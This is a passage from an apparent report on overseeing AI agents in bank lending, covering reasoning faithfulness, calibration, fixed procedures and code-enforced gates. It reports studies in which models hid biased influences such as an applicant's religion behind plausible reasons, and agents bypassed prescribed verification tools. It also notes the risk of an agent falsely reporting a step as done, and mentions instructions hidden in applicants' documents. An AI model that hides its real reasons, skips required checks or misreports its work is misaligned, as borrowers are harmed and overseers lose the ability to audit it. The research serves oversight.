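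People still need to check the output of professional AI tools. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. California now requires its courts to have policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output, and its state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

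### Stated reasons and actual causes

A reason is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. A model's reasoning can be relevant, correct and well cited without being faithful. Regulation B sets a similar requirement for lenders, who must report the factors they actually considered.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this on seven models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications as well as job and university applications. Their method has four steps:

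1. A language model suggests features that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion or style of writing.
2. Software writes two versions of each application that are meant to differ only in that feature.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and explains its reasoning.
4. The researchers count the pairs in which the decision changed. They report a hidden influence if the changes go significantly more often in one direction and the model gave the feature as a reason in at most 30% of those pairs.

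Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, though each explanation would have looked reasonable on its own.

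The applicant's own fluency also influenced some models. Gemma 3 27B approved formally written applications 4.4 percentage points more often, usually without mentioning their tone. Five of the seven models favoured women in the loan test. These effects are small for any one applicant, but a 3.7-point difference across 2,500 applications amounts to about 90 approvals.

The tested models are no longer current. An edited application may also differ in more than the intended feature, so Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the candidate features after a quality check. They tested the method by planting secret preferences in a model, and the method found 85% of them.

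Training models to reason at length may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models often used a hint in the question without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work that found reasoning models much more faithful than others, but that work tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of hidden influences in a reasoning model as in a related model without that training.

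The practical test of a supposed cause is to change it and see whether the answer changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's "max" and "min" inputs to "a" and "b", it made the error in only one of 30, so the names had evidently misled the model.

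If the agent recommends refusing the manufacturer and gives the ratio of 3.2 as the reason, the bank can copy the file, lower the debt until the ratio is 2.0, and run each version 30 times. If the refusal rate stays the same, the ratio was not the deciding factor. Examining the model's internals may not yet be a substitute for this test. Karvonen and colleagues gave another model three tools for reading the tested model's internal activity, and none improved its predictions of which edits would change the tested model's behaviour.

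### Summaries in place of the facts

Large research tasks often pass through several agents, and a later agent may see only an earlier one's summary. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared sampled sentences at each stage of such systems with the material that the stage had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the results were:

| Text | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|
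| Passages copied from one web page | 3.8% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% |
| Research notes written from those results | 70.8% |
| Text by the agent that assembles the final report | 30.9% |

Missing and incomplete citations also count as mistakes, but 79% of the mistakes in the research notes were unsupported statements. Another system, MS-Agent, had mistakes in only 0.9% of its single-page summaries. Summarizing one document therefore seems much safer than merging several, although part of the difference may be because AI-Q used a weaker model for its research notes than for its final report. The automated verdicts matched human ones on 76% of a small sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

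Suppose one agent reads the manufacturer's accounts, loan agreements and application and writes "debt moderate, within limits". A second agent drafts the memo from that summary. The memo can pass a check against the summary, but neither states the debt, the earnings or the limit, so the officer cannot tell which limit the first agent meant.

### Confidence and calibration

A model's stated confidence would help an officer if it were calibrated, meaning that claims made with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. One common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the agent states 95% confidence that the loan is within policy and is wrong, that claim scores 0.90, whereas at 60% confidence it would score 0.36.

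*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this score to test 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

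The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so it does not show on its own how far to trust a model's stated confidence. Comparing stated confidence directly with accuracy is sometimes clearer. In a chart-reading test by Sánchez, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.3%.

Confidence can still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its probabilities were much too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures it did settle. A bank might use confidence to decide which memos to review first, without treating the percentages as accurate. This would not help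 much with the manufacturer's memo, though, because an agent that has received only the old policy has little reason to doubt it. Telling the agent to be more cautious may only make it defer without stating what is missing.

### A reliability score for capital markets work

Ahuja's Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score tries to measure whether a banker could defend a draft with the source documents in hand. A judge gives the draft 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions. A score of 0 means unusable, 3 means acceptable once a reviewer has verified specific claims, and 5 means ready for use. The right-hand column has the scores for the HCA bond terms that Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted:

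| Dimension | What the judge assesses | HCA example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Whether the main claims match the source | 5 |
| Evidence traceability | Whether a reviewer can find the passage behind each claim | 5 |
| Numerical consistency | Whether figures are right and agree with each other | 5 |
| Workflow completeness | Whether the model carried out every required step | 5 |
| Source discipline | Whether the model avoided unsupported additions | 4 |
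| Decision usefulness | Whether a banker could use the draft without major rework | 5 |
| Reviewability | Whether someone can check the draft and reproduce how the model made it | 5 |

The total is a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇s₇, where each s is a score and the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, the example scores 34 / 7 = 4.86. It lost one point on source discipline because the model guessed at missing terms, including the "typically 101%". Ahuja suggests different weights for different work. For extraction, source discipline has a weight of 0.15, so the total would be 4.85.

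The test covered five workflows: extracting the terms of bond issues, extracting the terms of share issues and convertible notes, finding clauses in a collection of prospectuses, writing company profiles, and comparing takeovers. Four language models judged the outputs of the four models under test:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.09 |
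| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 3.15 |

All four judges put Llama last, so that result is fairly secure for these tasks, but the order of the other three models is less certain. Those three were within 0.22 points of each other, while GPT-5.5 as a judge gave scores 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than Sonnet did. The judges' rankings also varied, and those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost unrelated. Two of the judges were also models under test, and Sonnet gave the 4.86 to its own HCA extraction.

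The score has other limits. Ahuja, an investment banking practitioner and the sole author, chose the dimensions and weights from experience, and no human bankers scored the outputs. The models received only about the first 6,000 tokens, or word fragments, of each document, so the test could not show whether they would find a clause deep in a long prospectus. The test also did not include drafting, which is the kind of work the loan memo involved.

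An average can also hide a serious fault. If the memo scored 1 for factual accuracy, because it applied the wrong limit, and 5 on the other six dimensions, it would average 31 / 7 = 4.43, higher than any of the four models' averages. Ahuja recommends requiring at least 4.0 overall and at least 3 on every dimension. That rule would reject the memo. It would also reject Claude Opus 4.7's company profiles, which averaged 4.00 overall but only 2.67 for usefulness under the main judge.

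Even requiring a minimum score on each dimension works only if the judge has the right documents. A judge that received the memo with the old policy could reasonably give the memo a five on all seven dimensions.

### Less fluent writing or checkable passages

If polished writing makes people trust weak claims, agents could write less polished text. There is some support for this. Verma cites legal scholarship that fluent AI text encourages overreliance, and psychological research that people can take ease of reading as a sign of truth. A rough note also looks like a draft, which may prompt an officer to check it, though the officer may still miss errors.

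But "3.2x, OK, p. 14" contains the same mistake as the polished sentence, and it leaves less room for a version number or date that might reveal the problem. In the experiments above, the weak support came from missing evidence, merged sources and wrong pages. Rougher wording would not fix any of these problems, and it would make an accurate memo harder to use.

The alternative is to link each claim to the exact passage behind it. Sánchez calls such a link a "receipt". For the manufacturer's memo, the receipts might look like this:

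| Claim | Linked passage | Result of a check by ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| The debt would be $6.4 million | The total in the debt schedule | The figures match |
| Earnings are $2.0 million | The earnings line in the accounts | The figures match |
| The limit is 3.5 | The sentence on page 14 of the old policy | The sentence is there, but the policy is no longer in force |

Code can do some of this checking more reliably than a model. Verma found that when GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a citation with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time, so a plain text search would have flagged those citations. Improving the prompt was less effective. Instructions to check the page itself raised GPT-5.4's detection rate on court opinions from 59.8% to 73.2%, but also raised false alarms from 13.1% to 19.5%.

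Modest evidence suggests that passages can replace summaries without making the writing worse. Hirsch and colleagues changed AI-Q so that the agent assembling the report received passages from the cited pages instead of research notes. Over 50 tasks, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The overall quality score was almost unchanged, at 52.6 before and 52.4 after. The gain in supported claims could be partly chance, since the standard errors on that measure were about four points, and about three claims in ten still lacked support.

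Onweller and colleagues warn that working links to relevant pages may create false trust, and an officer might check a memo with 60 links less thoroughly than one with six. A link to a whole document is therefore of little use, while a link to one sentence lets the officer compare that sentence with the claim in a few seconds. The officer still has to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the conclusion, and the status check depends on an accurate policy register.

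A receipt identifies the evidence offered for a claim, which may differ from what caused the model to make it. To find out whether the ratio led to a refusal, a bank still has to change the ratio and run the case again. But the receipt is enough to expose the error about who may approve the manufacturer's loan, because it shows that the limit of 3.5 came from a policy the bank has withdrawn.

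## Fixing the steps in advance

A receipt shows that the agent relied on the withdrawn policy only after it has done so. The bank could act earlier by fixing the steps in advance: look up which policy is in force, read its limit, take debt and earnings from the accounts, divide debt by earnings, and compare the ratio with the limit. Banks already write lists like this as standard operating procedures, which are written instructions for carrying out a task, but getting an agent to follow one is hard.

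Process adherence is how far a run carried out the steps that the procedure prescribes. A simple measure is the share of the prescribed tools that the agent called. This ignores order, so an agent that approves the manufacturer's loan and then opens the policy would get full marks. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use a measure that includes order. They write a procedure as a set of constraints, each with a weight, and score a run as:

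C = 1 − (total weight of the broken constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

Suppose the bank gives a weight of 3 to the rule that the agent must read the limit before recording a decision, and a weight of 1 to each of four other rules. The agent that reads the policy too late breaks only the first rule and scores 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. When Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on invented arithmetic procedures, every model did worst on the overall order of the calls.

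### Advice and enforced order

An agent may not follow a procedure written in its instructions. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that compliance is probabilistic and that a single realistic set of instructions may contain more than twenty rules. An agent with an independent 99% chance of obeying each of 20 rules would obey all of them only 82% of the time. *PolicyGuide* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which even strong models struggled to follow the workflows they were given. Execution control can enforce the order of the steps, so that the agent cannot reach the decision without going through the earlier ones.

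Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured the difference. They gave an agent a purchasing project with steps such as choosing a supplier and placing the order. A simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each permitted step exactly once. These are the results for Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, when it did not reason before each turn:

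| What the agent had | Projects completed without an error |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 38% |
| The conversation and an accurate checklist | 55% |
| A direct instruction at each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, and software that refused forbidden steps | 98% |

In one run, the model wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then did it again. When the same model reasoned before each turn, results with instructions and with enforcement no longer differed significantly. In another test, where the software had to determine from free text whether a step was due, enforcement made a smaller model do worse than it had with the conversation alone.

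Enforcing the order of steps is therefore most useful for steps that software can verify, such as whether the agent opened the policy register. It is harder to verify from a log whether the agent looked closely enough at the manufacturer's dependence on one customer.

### Code that decides from extracted facts

One way to enforce the steps is to have the model only extract facts, such as debt and earnings, and leave the decision to ordinary code. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends this when the inputs are unstructured but people can already write down the decision rule. It also helps if software can check the extracted facts, for example by searching the source for a quotation. The pattern does not suit cases where people don't already know how to decide. On the loan file, it would work well for deciding who may approve the loan, but not for deciding whether the manufacturer is a good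 borrower.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on medical guidelines. In the main comparison, code and a language model received identical facts about lung cancer patients and had to choose the treatment scenario that the guideline prescribed. The code agreed with the scenarios taken from clinicians' plans 79.9% of the time. The model's highest agreement was 59.5%, when its prompt contained the guideline's rules word for word. Asking it to reason step by step gave 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples lowered agreement to 35.4%.

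The code's agreement with the clinicians depended heavily on the facts it received. It agreed with them 67.0% of the time when the model had to extract the facts from the records into fixed fields, but only 24.7% of the time when the model wrote a free-text profile and estimated the stage of the disease itself. On a separate multiple-choice test, where the rules often left several options open, the design beat the best alternative by less than half a percentage point.

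Lu and colleagues tested only small models, and a current frontier model would probably apply written rules more accurately. Code still has the advantage of always reaching the same decision from the same facts. In the manufacturer's case, the bank can therefore focus its checks on the two extracted figures and the limit.

Someone also has to turn the policy into code. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank that extracts the rules from internal lending policies, then checks corporate loan files against them for exceptions, missing information and possible violations. Extracting the rules automatically could save a lot of work, but if the system misread a limit, the error would affect every file. Lu and colleagues also used models to draft their rules, then reviewed the code themselves and froze it before the tests.

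### A fixed sequence of narrow agents

A bank can also split the work among several agents and fix the order in which they run. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a system they deployed for a US consumer credit product, which carries out the identity checks known as "know your customer". A coordinating agent runs four narrower ones in sequence:

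1. One verifies the applicant's identity documents.
2. One retrieves data from a credit bureau.
3. One checks whether the policy on bank transfers applies.
4. One determines whether the applicant needs extra verification.

Each agent passes a structured result to the next. Separate software extracts the necessary fields from each document and removes personal details, so the model never receives the raw document. This also makes instructions hidden in an applicant's papers less likely to reach the model, although a malicious value could still get through in one of the fields.

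The earlier process, which combined manual work and fixed rules, handled about 100 cases a day and took a median of two to three days per case. With the agents, about four in five cases finished on the same day. The rest went to human reviewers and finished within a week, so some of those applicants may have waited longer than before. Guda and colleagues report the system's speed but not how often its decisions were right, and the underlying records are confidential.

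The fixed sequence also systematically applied an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped the extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new policy still needed a person's approval, and the system kept requiring the extra checks. Internal auditors found the error, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The account is inconsistent about whether the approval step caused the delay or was added later as a remedy, but in either case, following the sequence did not ensure that the policy was current.

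Another group, about one in nine legitimate applicants, never entered the sequence because the product required two working means of contact, such as a mobile number and an email address, and they had only one. The developers considered a separate route for them but judged it too expensive.

Sending one case in five to a person appears to be unusual. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* examined 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a tool that lets people connect programs with little coding. It traced whether a model's output could reach a step that affects an outside service, such as sending an email or updating a database:

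| What stands between the model and the outside service | Share of workflows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.52% |
| Rules, format checks or other program logic, but no person | 41.80% |
| A person, on at least one path | 2.78% |
| No path to an outside service found | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 6.20% |

In 68.32% of the workflows, model output could reach an outside service with no human review that the researchers could detect. Many public workflows are demonstrations, and their designs do not show what happens when they run. Some of the outside actions are minor, such as posting a message. But the steps in these workflows are largely fixed, and fixing them did not by itself add a human review before the action. If the manufacturer's bank wants a senior officer to review the loan, it has to make that review one of the steps.

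### One step at a time

A third design has one agent do all the work but hides later steps from it. A server gives the agent one instruction at a time, releasing the next after the agent carries out the current one and reports the result. Schabert and Peters (2026) describe this in *One Step at a Time* as a deliberate trade of autonomy for predictability, and their experiment is the most direct test of that trade.

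The experiment used a public collection of business tasks with simulated tools, covering 13 domains such as patient intake, dangerous goods classification and business customer verification. Each procedure stated its requirements formally, using words such as "MUST" and naming the exact tool for each step. The agent received the same procedure either in full in its prompt or one step at a time. There were 15,475 trials across four open-weight models.

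Schabert and Peters counted a run as adherent if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. They define grounded success as the share of all trials in which the agent was both adherent and correct. It's a weaker standard than evidential support, because an agent can call a tool and ignore what it returns. These results pool 12 domains, since the thirteenth had too many branches for the measure to work:

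| Whole procedure → one step at a time | Ministral 3 8B | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM 5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherent runs | 76% → 95% | 86% → 97% | 92% → 99% | 95% → 99% |
| Grounded success | 61.0% → 67.5% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 84.8% → 82.0% | 85.5% → 83.8% |
| Change in outcome accuracy, in points | +2.3 | −2.5 | −4.7 | −3.8 |

When given the whole procedure, the models answered correctly without following it in 2.1% to 4.5% of trials. Releasing the procedure step by step cut that rate to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

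The problem is much larger than average in business verification, which resembles the checks a bank makes on a company like the manufacturer. With the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers there used none of the prescribed verification tools. DeepSeek V3.2 answered 73 of the 90 cases correctly, but only 37 of those answers followed the procedure, and the other 36 bypassed the tools. With step release, it answered only 35 correctly, all of them through the procedure. A bank that tracked only outcome accuracy would think the agent had become half as good, even though nearly all the lost answers were ones it could not have justified. Kimi K2.5 improved with step release, from 37 correct answers that followed the procedure to 54.

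Step release also made the agents' routes more uniform. Among runs that followed the procedure, the share using the most common sequence of tools rose from 65% to 78% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 70% to 77% for GLM 5. The smaller gains for the other two models may be due to chance. Ministral, the smallest of the four, took more distinct routes than before, even though it followed the procedure more often.

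### Limits of the adherence gain

Part of the gain in adherence follows from the design, because an agent that receives single steps must report on each before it gets the next, while one with the whole procedure can jump to an answer. However, the server relies on the agent's own report, so an agent could claim to have done a step it had skipped. The low rate of ungrounded answers suggests that these models seldom did so on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues closed this gap in their purchasing test by counting a step as done only when it had a valid receipt.

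The threshold is also lenient for a regulated decision. An agent that looked up the manufacturer's debt and earnings but never opened the lending policy would count as adherent because it used two of three tools. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, step release lowered adherence for the two strongest models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5.

That reversal is uncertain too, because the benchmark does not list the tools each case needs. The researchers inferred the list from correct runs, and whichever method those runs used, the whole procedure or step release, the other looked worse. Ministral was the only model whose ungrounded answers dropped under every definition they tried.

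Two features of the experiment may have favoured step release. The researchers corrected faulty procedures using step records from the same tasks they later scored. Step release also came with shorter instructions and some extra guidance, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from enforcing the order.

### What the predictability costs

Step release cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per case and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, mainly because the software resent the growing conversation to the model at every step. For Kimi K2.5, the cost rose from about 2 cents to 4 cents, which hardly matters for a $6.4 million credit decision. Fixed steps need not be expensive. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agents that choose their own steps use more computing than fixed workflows do. On one of the medical tests by Lu and colleagues, the design with coded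 rules needed two model calls per case, compared with about 21 for a team of agents that discussed the case.

The loss of accuracy matters more. The three stronger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of outcome accuracy, but they lost different kinds of answers. DeepSeek V3.2 lost only ungrounded answers. Kimi K2.5 lost about 2.1 points of ungrounded answers and 1.7 points of grounded ones, while most of GLM 5's loss was in grounded answers. A bank that has to justify its decisions loses fairly little by giving up ungrounded answers, but losing grounded ones brings it no compensating benefit.

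The losses were much larger on some branching procedures, where the right next step depends on what the agent has just found. Averaged over the four models, grounded success fell by 21.6 points in classifying videos and by 14.0 in one task on referral fraud. But it rose by 39.8 points in detecting faked web traffic, where agents given the whole procedure had often abandoned it. These figures come from as few as 30 cases per model, but the losses make sense because an agent that can't see the later branches may classify a case in a way that sends it down the wrong one.

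### The case for freer agents

When steps are fixed in advance, agents repeat any fault in the procedure on every case. In pilot runs by Schabert and Peters, a customer-service procedure put the test for escalating a complaint before the test for whether it was already resolved. Agents with step release scored 14 points lower than agents that could read both tests together. The step records made the fault easy to find, and reordering the tests cut the gap to four points, but a bank would first have to notice that something was wrong.

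Another procedure relied on a barcode tool whose results differed from the reference answers in 41% of cases. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45% when it received the steps one by one, and 57% when it had the whole procedure and could bypass the tool by reading the result from the case data. Schabert and Peters excluded this domain and regard the higher score as misleading, since the agent had not followed the procedure. However, most employers would want a warehouse worker to stop relying on a scanner once they realised it was broken. If the bank's loan procedure pointed to the old policy file, an agent with fixed steps would apply the 3.5 limit to every borrower, while an agent that could choose its own steps might notice the newer file beside it.

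Fixed procedures also miss cases that their designers didn't anticipate. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an agent that reads research papers and proposes improvements to recommendation software. Its developers first fixed the order of reading, checking and repair in code, but new kinds of paper kept requiring new branches. They eventually let the agent choose what to read and how to revise its proposals. Maintaining branches could be a serious burden in business too, since Pan and colleagues found deployed pipelines with more than 20 preset subtasks.

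Stronger models may have the most to lose. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, had models steer a simulated robot through buildings, either freely or inside one of two existing workflows:

| Model | Success when free | Success in the two workflows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0% | 49% and 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 65% and 69% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 62% and 62% |

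The workflows helped the weaker model but lowered the strongest model's score by 21 points. Claude Opus 5 did best when the help was optional. It succeeded 78% of the time when it could use both basic movements and a list of suggested destinations, compared with 70.7% with basic movements alone and 70% when it had to choose from the list. A workflow written around the weaknesses of last year's models could therefore hold back this year's models, and a bank that rarely revises its procedures might not notice.

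This evidence applies only partly to lending. Zhou and colleagues compared whole systems that differed in more than who chose the steps. A robot can also turn back after a wrong turn, and nobody is entitled to an explanation of its route. A bank has to show that it applied the policy in force, and usually getting the right answer from an agent that chooses its own steps does not show this. In the experiment by Schabert and Peters, the stronger models still bypassed the business-verification tools in about a third to a half of their correct answers.

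The bank can fix some steps and leave others open. AgentX let its agent investigate freely, but the harness controlled permissions, budgets and output checks. One problem with this freedom was that the agent kept reading without committing to a proposal, so AgentX required it to submit a complete proposal before revising anything.

For the manufacturer's file, the steps that determine who may approve the loan follow from a written limit, and missing one of them breaks the bank's rules. Fixing their order has little downside. The agent could still choose how to investigate the business, and could follow up a footnote about a large customer even though no procedure calls for it. Only the five steps from finding the policy in force to comparing the ratio with its limit would be fixed, and they are few enough for the bank to check in full whenever the lending policy changes.

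## Enforcing rules outside the model

Fixing the steps makes the agent compare the ratio with the limit, but does not stop it from recording a junior approval afterwards. A gate, which is a rule run by ordinary code, can block the approval before the harness records it, whereas an instruction only changes what the model is likely to propose.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write a gate as a function:

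g(tool name, values, state of the records) → allow or reject

For the loan file, the tool might be "record approval", and the values would include the approving officer's rank. The gate reads the debt, the earnings and the limit from the bank's records and rejects a junior officer's approval because the ratio of debt to earnings is above the limit. The agent receives the reason for the rejection and can try something else.

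### What a gate adds to an instruction

A gate is most useful when the organisation's own software would accept a forbidden action. Reddy and colleagues studied a simulated airline whose cancellation tool will cancel any existing booking, even when this breaks the airline's policy, which appears only in the agent's instructions. In 78% of the failures with a small model, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error, so nothing in the run would have alerted the airline.

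They wrote four gates and ran each of 50 tasks five times:

| | Instructions only | Instructions and gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, average success | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, success in all five runs | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, average success | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Both models are old. Reddy and colleagues reproduced the first gain with 15 new runs per task, but they did not repeat the GPT-5.2 test. In one task, the customer gave false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them did so in at most one. The false information did not affect the gate, which read the booking itself.

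The gates varied widely in accuracy. One blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly, while a baggage gate was right in only two of its 42 blocks. Agents don't always recover after a correct block. In one task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five times. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the policy, adding gates brought no improvement. The manufacturer's bank should therefore first check whether its loan database already rejects a junior approval above the limit.

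### Rules about a sequence of steps

Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general form for such rules:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is its path (the steps it has completed so far), s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The function returns the probability that the action would break the rule, which is either 0 or 1 for most practical rules. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same four inputs can reproduce the result.

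Ordinary access control uses only the agent A and the type of the action s*. For example, it either lets an agent send email or does not. An instruction in the prompt makes some paths less likely but does not evaluate any of them, so it is not a rule in this sense.

Suppose the bank lets its agent read the manufacturer's confidential accounts and also lets it email outside valuers. Once the agent has read the accounts, an officer must approve any email to an outsider. As a function, π = 1 if s* is an email to an outsider and P contains a reading of the accounts with no approval after it, and π = 0 otherwise:

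| Steps so far | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the application form | Email the valuer | 0 (allow) |
| The agent reads the accounts | Email the valuer | 1 (block) |
| The agent reads the accounts, then an officer approves the email | Email the valuer | 0 (allow) |

The email could be identical in all three rows, so a check of the email alone would treat them alike and get at least one wrong. Checking only the reading step would not help either, because the agent has a good reason to read the accounts. The gate only has to store whether the agent has read the accounts since the last approval, not the whole path.

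The shared record Σ matters when two agents break a rule together. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial firm where one agent advises on deals and another trades. If the advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then passes a task to the trading agent, confidential information may cross a barrier even though each agent stays within its own permissions.

When several rules return fractions, they combine as v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, the chance that the action breaks at least one rule if the rules are independent. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, which might be enough to block an action that no single rule treats as a likely violation. In the paper's own software, the fractions only indicate how serious a concern is and are not yet real probabilities. A yes-or-no rule is easier to defend for deciding who may approve a loan.

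The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and two of its authors work at Kyvvu, which is developing such a rule engine. In the airline test, the harness lets an action through if a gate crashes. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a failed engine should instead block everything where regulation demands a guarantee, which seems the better default for a loan approval.

Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that even a perfectly reliable gate can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an identifiable step, which the gate can then block. A daily cap on transfers meets this condition. If the cap is $10,000 and the agent has already sent $9,000 that day, the gate can block a further transfer of $2,000. The gate cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it must allow or block the payment before any confirmation is due. If it allows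 the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the agent would have confirmed.

The duty to notify a refused applicant has the same form. A gate could block further refusals while a notice is overdue, but it cannot make anyone send the notice.

Ray also separates rules that code can check exactly from rules that need a judgement about meaning, such as "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient". Code can check the recipient against a list, but deciding whether the text contains personal data usually takes a model or a statistical classifier, which will sometimes be wrong. A stricter setting will generally catch more violations but also block more legitimate emails.

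### From a written policy to working gates

Writing gates by hand takes time, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to extract them from written policies. Ordinary code then compared each extracted rule with the list of tools and found structural faults in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. The model turned a clause about authenticating the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no customer could have got past it. A bank would create the same deadlock if "check the lending policy before using any tool" also blocked the tool that opens the policy.

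Some rules are well formed but still faulty. Yu and colleagues replayed old transcripts through the rules and found that one rule from the system's development would have blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs that had succeeded without it. The manufacturer's bank could do the same with its 200 old files. Kaptein and colleagues similarly recommend that new rules at first only log what they would have blocked.

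With the repaired gates, the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent also made fewer record-changing calls, 116 instead of 353. The airline's starting figure drops from 66.3% to 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the clause on when customers must confirm a change. Enforcing a policy in code requires choosing one reading of every clause, and at a bank the policy's owner should make that choice, rather than a programmer or a model.

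Commercial systems often mix gates with guidance, which can make their results hard to interpret. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that intervenes at five points. It can block a request before the agent starts planning, add a procedure to the agent's instructions, add advice to tool descriptions, pause for a person's approval before a sensitive tool runs, and reformat the final answer. The system raised success rates on two sets of business tasks by 15 to 38 percentage points.

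Those gains are weak evidence for gates. Shlomov and colleagues also tested the policies in stages on one set of tasks, but all five policies in that test were guidance text, which doesn't block any action. One told the agent to divide a total by the number of cases when a user asked for an average. The test shows that better instructions help.

### A written policy against four outside mechanisms

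de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, compared the two approaches directly on banking decisions. Both work at the AI lab of the bank Santander. They generated synthetic cases of five kinds, including credit approvals, fraud alerts and sanctions checks. Each case had a risk score and a completeness score between 0 and 1, an amount of money, and up to five warning flags. Llama 3.1 70B had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline, and explain why.

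In one arrangement, the model received a written policy and interpreted it without any outside check. The other arrangement added four mechanisms:

- **Gates** settled the clear cases. They declined a case with a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag, for example, and deferred one with completeness below 0.15. One more gate could override the model's decision afterwards if completeness was below 0.3.
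- **A text check** rejected arguments that were too short or repetitive. After two failed retries, it escalated the case.
- **Outside generation of options** produced three candidate decisions before the model scored them, so the model could not leave one out.
- **A sealed random seed** kept the model from adjusting its scores to the random process that had produced the options.

The study mainly examined deferrals. A deferral helps the person who receives the case only if it explains what is missing and what would settle the matter. A program used a checklist to give each deferral three scores from 0 to 1, for how specific it was (s), how well it explained the problem (e), and whether it stated what would resolve the case (r). A deferral counted as empty if s or e was below 0.3. Its information score was (s × e × r)^(1/3). One deferral that gave "the complexity of the situation" as its reason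 scored 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20, so it counted as empty, with an information score of 0.28.

For the decisions themselves, the study used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. With only two possible answers, it is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

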